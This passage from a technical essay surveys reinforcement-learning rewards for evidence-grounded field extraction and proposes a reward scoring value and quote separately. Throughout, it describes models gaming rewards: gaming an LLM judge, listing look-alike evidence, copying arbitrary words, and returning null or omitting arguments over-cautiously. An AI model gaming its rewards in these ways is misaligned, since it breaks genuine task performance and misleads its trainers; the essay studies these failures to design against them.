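| 500 at [21,24) | 1 | +1.73 |
| 500 at [22,25) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 450 at [21,24) | 0 | −0.58 |
| null | 0 | −0.58 |

Training discourages the correct fee with a miscounted offset exactly as much as the invented fee.

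A model might learn to count characters, as intended, although a search function can already do this without error. It might also write long lists of numbered characters before answering, or more often choose values near the start of the document, where counting is easier. If failures carry a penalty, it might return null for anything on a later page. No experiment here tests which of these would happen.

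### Training runs that reward evidence

None of the training runs below rewards a model for character offsets it writes itself. *Harnessing Generative LLMs for Enhanced Financial Event Entity Extraction Performance* (2025) trains a model to write start and end offsets in JSON, but it uses supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct numbers from examples.

*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rewards models for finding unsupported passages in another model's answer and copying them into a list. The reward is the F1 score over character positions, or 1 if both the model's list and the gold list are empty. Dong and colleagues warn that when a gold span has only a few words, an error of one token can cut the score from 1.0 to 0.2.

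The rule for empty lists also favours caution. Let h be the probability that the answer contains an error, and f the average score of the model's spans when there is one. The expected score is h · f for listing spans and 1 − h for an empty list. With f = 0.5, listing spans scores higher only if h is above two thirds.

The results fit this incentive. Compared with training only on examples, GRPO raised precision from 57.5% to 66.4% but lowered recall from 59.9% to 55.1%. Dong and colleagues' own method, which adds hints from a larger model during training, brought recall back to 59.8% and kept the gain in precision. An earlier system, RL4HS, also used this kind of reward and needed a correction for class imbalance.

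Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a 7B model on a task much closer to filling records. It extracts events from news, medical and security texts, together with their arguments, such as the attacker or the place. One of the six parts of the reward tests containment:

```
groundedness = ½ · (share of event words found in the text
                    + share of arguments found in the text)
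```

Adding this part to a basic reward for accuracy and valid format raised the average F1 from 27.4 to 28.7, and all six parts together reached 30.8. But this part also increased the number of missing arguments by 2,422, more than any other part did. Adjali and colleagues interpret this as over-cautious extraction, which the formula may explain. If two of three extracted arguments occur in the text, the share is 2/3, and leaving out the one that doesn't occur raises it to 1.

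The containment test may not have been necessary to reduce invented text. Hallucinations fell by 152 to 196 under every variant of the reward, including those without the test.

Two other parts of the reward count predictions without checking them. The coverage part rises with the number of events and arguments until that number reaches the gold number, and the over-generation part falls when the number exceeds it. A model could therefore get full marks on groundedness, coverage and over-generation by copying the right number of arbitrary words, as long as it uses valid event types. Only the parts that compare the content with gold annotations prevent this. One of these, a word-overlap score that penalises spans longer than the gold span, was the most useful single addition and raised the average F1 to 29.0.

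Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond path selection*, had a model cite the text behind each relation it extracted from scientific papers. Part of their reward is

```
(1 if the cited text occurs in the source)
    − λ · (length of citation / length of sentence)²
```

The penalty applies only to citations above a set length. If the penalty applied to the invoice, it would be λ for citing the whole line and (9/25)²λ ≈ 0.13λ for citing "Fee: €500". The penalty prevents a model from citing the whole document, but any short phrase from the text still gets full marks. F1 for relations rose from 48.8 with a plain accuracy reward to 54.6 with Li and colleagues' reward, but they added three things to the reward at once, so the gain may not come from the citations.

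*Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) rewards a model for locating text, but with boxes on a page image rather than character offsets. For page layouts, the score is 0.3 times the overlap of the boxes plus 0.7 times the similarity of the text. A model with perfect text would therefore still score 0.7 even if its boxes had no overlap with the correct ones.

Other projects reward the model for choosing whole passages, so it doesn't have to count characters. *Veri-R1* (2025) rewards overlap between the evidence the model selects and the gold set. To guard against lucky guesses, it also makes the reward for a correct verdict depend on finding gold evidence. *LongR* (2026) describes two similar approaches for long documents. One rewards the model for choosing among chunks that a program cut in advance, and the other trains a second model to score the evidence.

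In some of these projects, models exploited the reward. *LongTraceRL* (2026) combined a score for the answer with one for mentioning the right evidence. In the main run, only correct answers could earn the evidence score. When wrong answers could earn it too, the model drifted towards listing names from the text that looked like gold evidence. Its total reward was higher than in the main run, but its average test score was lower, at 57.1 instead of 59.0.

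*MEMENTO* (2026) reports that the model being trained often gamed the language model that judged its answers. The project had to screen answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before rewarding them. A judge that scores whether a quote supports a value could have the same weakness, since training would reward any output the judge wrongly accepts. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses an entailment model to judge support and rewards correct refusals separately.

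Gold spans can also be wrong, and wrong spans produce bad rewards. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) rejected an F1 reward for spans because the small model that produced its training examples couldn't mark them reliably, so it rewards only the yes-or-no verdict.

### How to reward a null

A reward for extraction has to make null worthwhile when the document lacks a value, without making it the safe answer everywhere. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), which trains models on receipts with 19 fields, does this with four cases:

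| | Field is on the receipt | Field is not on the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a value | S, from 0 to 1 for the match | −0.5 |
| Model returns null | 0 | +0.3 |

If the field is on the receipt with probability π, returning a value scores πS − 0.5(1 − π) on average and returning null scores 0.3(1 − π). Returning a value is better when π is above 0.44 if S = 1, or above 0.62 if S = 0.5.

Returning null everywhere scores 0.3 for each absent field. On a receipt that lacks 10 of the 19 fields, that averages 0.16 per field, far below a good extraction but better than a careless one. The table also doesn't discourage guessing when a field is certainly on the receipt, because a wrong value then scores about 0, the same as null.

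### A reward that scores value and evidence separately

These results suggest a design in which the model returns a value and a short quote, and a program handles the remaining steps. No one has tested this exact combination, and the weights are only illustrative.

The program first searches for the quote, which must occur exactly once in the source text. It then searches for the value, or its original wording, inside the quote, where it must also occur once. This gives the value's span without any counting by the model. L is the highest overlap score between this span and the accepted gold spans, or 0 if a search fails or the quote is too long. Each field then earns:

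```
field is in the document:
    correct value      0.7 + 0.3 · L
    null               0
    wrong value        −0.5

field is not in the document:
    null               0.3
    any value          −0.5
```

For the fee in the invoice, "500" with the quote "Fee: €500" scores 1, and "500" with the quote "Deposit: €500" scores 0.7. Null scores 0, and "450" scores −0.5. If a group contains one of each, the average score is 0.3, so training reinforces both answers with the right value. Once every answer in the group has the right value, the average is between 0.7 and 1, and training starts to discourage answers that quote the deposit.

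A wrong value gets no credit for its evidence, following the lesson from *LongTraceRL*. The model loses up to a full point for missing a field, so it no longer benefits from returning null everywhere. When a field is certainly in the document, guessing is worthwhile only if the value is right more than a third of the time, assuming the quote is right too.

Each part still lets some errors through:

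| Part | What it still lets through |
|---|---|
| Program computes the offsets | A genuine quote that doesn't support the value |
| Value compared with gold | A correct value from memory or a lucky guess |
| Location compared with gold spans | A pointer that the model attached afterwards. Good evidence that annotators missed also scores 0 |
| Limit on quote length | A short quote that leaves out a heading the reader needs |
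| Cost for missing fields | Guesses that are right often enough to pay |
| Support tested on held-out data | Errors that don't occur in the test documents |

The last row refers to documents in which people have marked the passages that support each field. The model never trains on these documents, which should include repeated amounts, fields in an unusual order and missing fields. A developer can stop training if the reward keeps rising while support on these documents falls. But if the developer repeatedly adjusts the reward using the same documents, the documents gradually stop being an independent test.

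The reward still doesn't show whether the model used the passage. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing the model whenever its citation moves to another passage because words were planted there, but they haven't trained a model with this penalty. They always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model might just learn to ignore the last words.

Varying the documents may work better. If a program gives each training invoice a random deposit and fee, and updates the gold values and any totals to match, a model that treats the fee as equal to the deposit will usually be wrong. Memorized amounts won't help either, so reading the right amount becomes the easiest way to score well. The edited documents must stay plausible, because models may detect the changes. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B output both the false value and the true one in about a quarter of cases, with an objection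 that the source looked wrong.
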